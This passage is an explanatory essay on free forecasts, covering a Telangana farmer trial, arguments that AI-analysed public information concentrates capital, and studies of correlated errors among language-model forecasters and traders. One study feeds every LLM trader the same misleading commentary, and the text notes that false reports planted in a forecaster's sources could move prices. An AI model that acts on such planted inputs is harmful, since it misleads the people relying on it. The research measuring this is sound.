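Among all the farmers offered a forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7% (p = 0.040) and the well-being index by 0.06 (p = 0.048). These gains are modest and only just meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Burlig and colleagues note that the increase in the index was more than four times what another study found for emergency loans, and that forecasts cost far less to supply than the loans.

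*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), a University of Chicago summary, reports that farmers who were less well off at the start had the largest increase in profits, though it gives no figures. Even if this is right, it doesn't show whether forecasts narrow the gap between small farmers and large landowners or grain merchants, because the trial compared small farmers only with one another.

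News of the forecast doesn't seem to have spread far. The researchers also surveyed farmers in the forecast villages who had not received it, and found no sign that their beliefs had moved towards it. The estimate is imprecise, but it gives reason to doubt that a free forecast will reach everyone by word of mouth. In the trial, someone visited each household, and the researchers worked with an agricultural institute that farmers respected, so a public service that only ran a website might do much less good.

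An accurate forecast can also expose people to risks it doesn't cover. The monsoon arrived when predicted, but heavy floods hit Telangana in early July. Farmers who had received a good forecast had planted more crops, and more valuable ones. They reported about $200 more in flood losses than similar farmers without the forecast, and their farm profits did not clearly rise. Flood insurance might have protected them, but the policy in this trial covered only a late monsoon. The insured farmers invested more but had no measurable improvement in well-being, perhaps because the insurance didn't tell them whether a good season was coming. A poor household might do best with both a forecast and a broader insurance policy.

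The trial also included only about 500 households, too few to noticeably change the price of cotton. If every farmer in the state received good news and planted more, the price might fall. Buyers would benefit, but farmers might lose part of the gain measured in the trial.

### Who can afford to act on a free forecast?

Large companies use free forecasts too. *Do Firms Adapt to Seasonal Climate Forecasts?* (Charoenwong and Tomar, 2026) compares the effects of predicted and unexpected weather on listed American companies. Profits were better when the US government's seasonal forecasts had predicted the weather, which suggests that companies use the forecasts to prepare. They adapted more when the forecasts were more accurate.

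*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that free information will increasingly favour people who are already rich. In the past, someone could profit from public information by being unusually good at analysing it. If AI lets everybody analyse it equally well, the main difference left between people is whether they have the money to act on it. The gains should then flow to "those with most access to capital", who can invest them and gain even more the next time. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a "capital singularity", very few people or organisations, or even just one, would control most of the money, information and market power.

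Suppose a free and reliable forecast predicts that the price of rice will rise by 20% in the months after harvest. A merchant stores $100,000 worth of rice and makes $20,000, while a family stores $100 worth and makes $20. The merchant gains more money, but is still 1,000 times as rich as the family. But if the family has to sell its rice at harvest, for example to repay a loan, it gains nothing from the forecast, even if it understands the forecast well, and relative inequality grows.

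But free forecasts also take away an advantage of being rich. In Arrow's model of investors, richer people earn higher returns because they can spread the cost of better information over larger investments. If the best information is free, this advantage disappears. Inequality would then rise only if rich people's greater ability to act on forecasts outweighs the advantage they lose. Vincent and colleagues offer no data on this. They acknowledge that past evidence is unclear on whether larger pools of money earn higher returns, but predict that with AI they will.

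The farmers in Telangana were less constrained than this argument suggests. Those who received good news spent an average of $442 more on their farms, an increase of almost a third, so many of them must have been able to raise the money. The largest estimated gain in well-being went to farmers who received bad news, although the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Farmers can respond to bad news by planting less, which requires no capital. Free forecasts may therefore help poor people more when the best response is to avoid an expense than when it is to make a large investment.

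Lending could help with the second kind of response. A bank that trusted a forecast of a good season could lend farmers more before planting. But banks can also lend less because of a forecast, and the people who most need a loan to get through a bad year might then be unable to borrow.

Vincent and colleagues propose a different solution, in which journalists, researchers and others who produce information form organisations to bargain with AI companies over its use. These organisations would release some information only on certain conditions, such as payment or limits on how companies use it. This might help pay for the news that AI forecasters depend on. The same reasoning gives much less support to restricting the forecasts themselves. If the Potsdam Institute had withheld its forecast to stop large companies from profiting, the farmers in Telangana would have had only their own guesses.

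### When everyone uses the same forecaster

A popular free forecaster could also lead many people to make the same mistake at once, as in the example of the 20 grain importers. Using many copies of an AI system offers little protection, because they tend to be wrong about the same things.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* by having ten copies of a small language model trade in a simulated prediction market. For each of 50 questions, the agents bet on which of two answers was true. Each agent received the current price and bought an answer only if it assigned that answer a higher probability than the price implied.

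Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 would mean that the agents erred independently and 1 that they always erred together. If two agents are each wrong 30% of the time, they are both wrong on 9% of questions when their errors are independent, but on about 24% when the correlation is 0.70. Begin and colleagues express the value of a group of *N* agents with correlation *ρ* as an equivalent number of independent ones:

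*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are worth about 1.4 independent agents, and a thousand such agents are worth about the same. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 agents did about equally well.

Much of the correlation seems to come from preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns to give the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. In a larger version, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. So a developer can improve each forecaster while making them less useful as checks on one another.

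Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, helped almost as much. The models were small, though, and the questions were about common misconceptions, not future events. The models had probably learned many of the same misconceptions, so the correlation may be higher here than in real forecasting.

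In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found that diversity may be harder to achieve as models improve. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each model's response that followed the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The rest of the response was more similar among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to this similarity, so buying forecasts from several companies may offer less protection than it seems to.

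Similar behaviour is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. At first, all the traders bought and sold at random. As language models that could see the true value replaced these traders, the price followed that value more closely. When models made up the whole market, the price differed from the true value by only 1.3 to 2.1 on average, depending on the model.

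The researchers then gave every model the same misleading commentary in each round, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. The more models in the market, the less accurate the price became. With no random traders left, the average error was five to seven times the baseline. Only 42 to 68% of the models' orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was harmless and mixed.

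Both conditions were artificial, since nobody can show real traders an asset's true value and real commentary is rarely so unanimous. But a free forecast that everyone reads could resemble either one. People who trust it help move prices towards their proper level when it is accurate, and away from that level when it is wrong or someone has planted false reports in its sources.

People may have good reason to rely too much on a public forecast even when they know it is unreliable. Suppose many traders each estimate the value of a tonne of grain. Their private estimates and a public forecast are all typically off by $6, and the errors are independent. A trader who only wants to know the true value should give their own estimate and the forecast equal weight. The private errors then cancel out across the market, but half the public error remains, so the traders' average estimate is typically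 off by $3.

But a trader who plans to resell the grain next week also cares what other traders will think it is worth, and they have all seen the public forecast. If matching them matters as much as being right, and everyone reasons this way, the best weight for each trader to give the public forecast is two-thirds. The average estimate is typically off by $4. Each trader's own estimate is still better than it would be without the forecast, with a typical error of about $4.50 instead of $6. But the average estimate is less accurate, because without the public forecast the private errors would almost completely cancel out.

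A poor forecast can also make individual traders less accurate. Suppose the public forecast is typically off by $18, and matching others matters four times as much to traders as being right. Each trader then does best by giving the forecast a weight of about 36%, and their estimate is typically off by $7.50, compared with $6 if nobody had published a forecast. A free forecaster is most likely to do this kind of damage in financial markets, where people make money by anticipating one another. This is less of a concern for a farmer deciding when to plant, since the rain doesn't depend on what other farmers believe.

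The farmers in Telangana also moved their beliefs only part of the way towards the forecast. The forecast turned out to be right, so they gained less from it than they could have. In a year when it was wrong, the same caution would have kept many of them from making the full mistake together.
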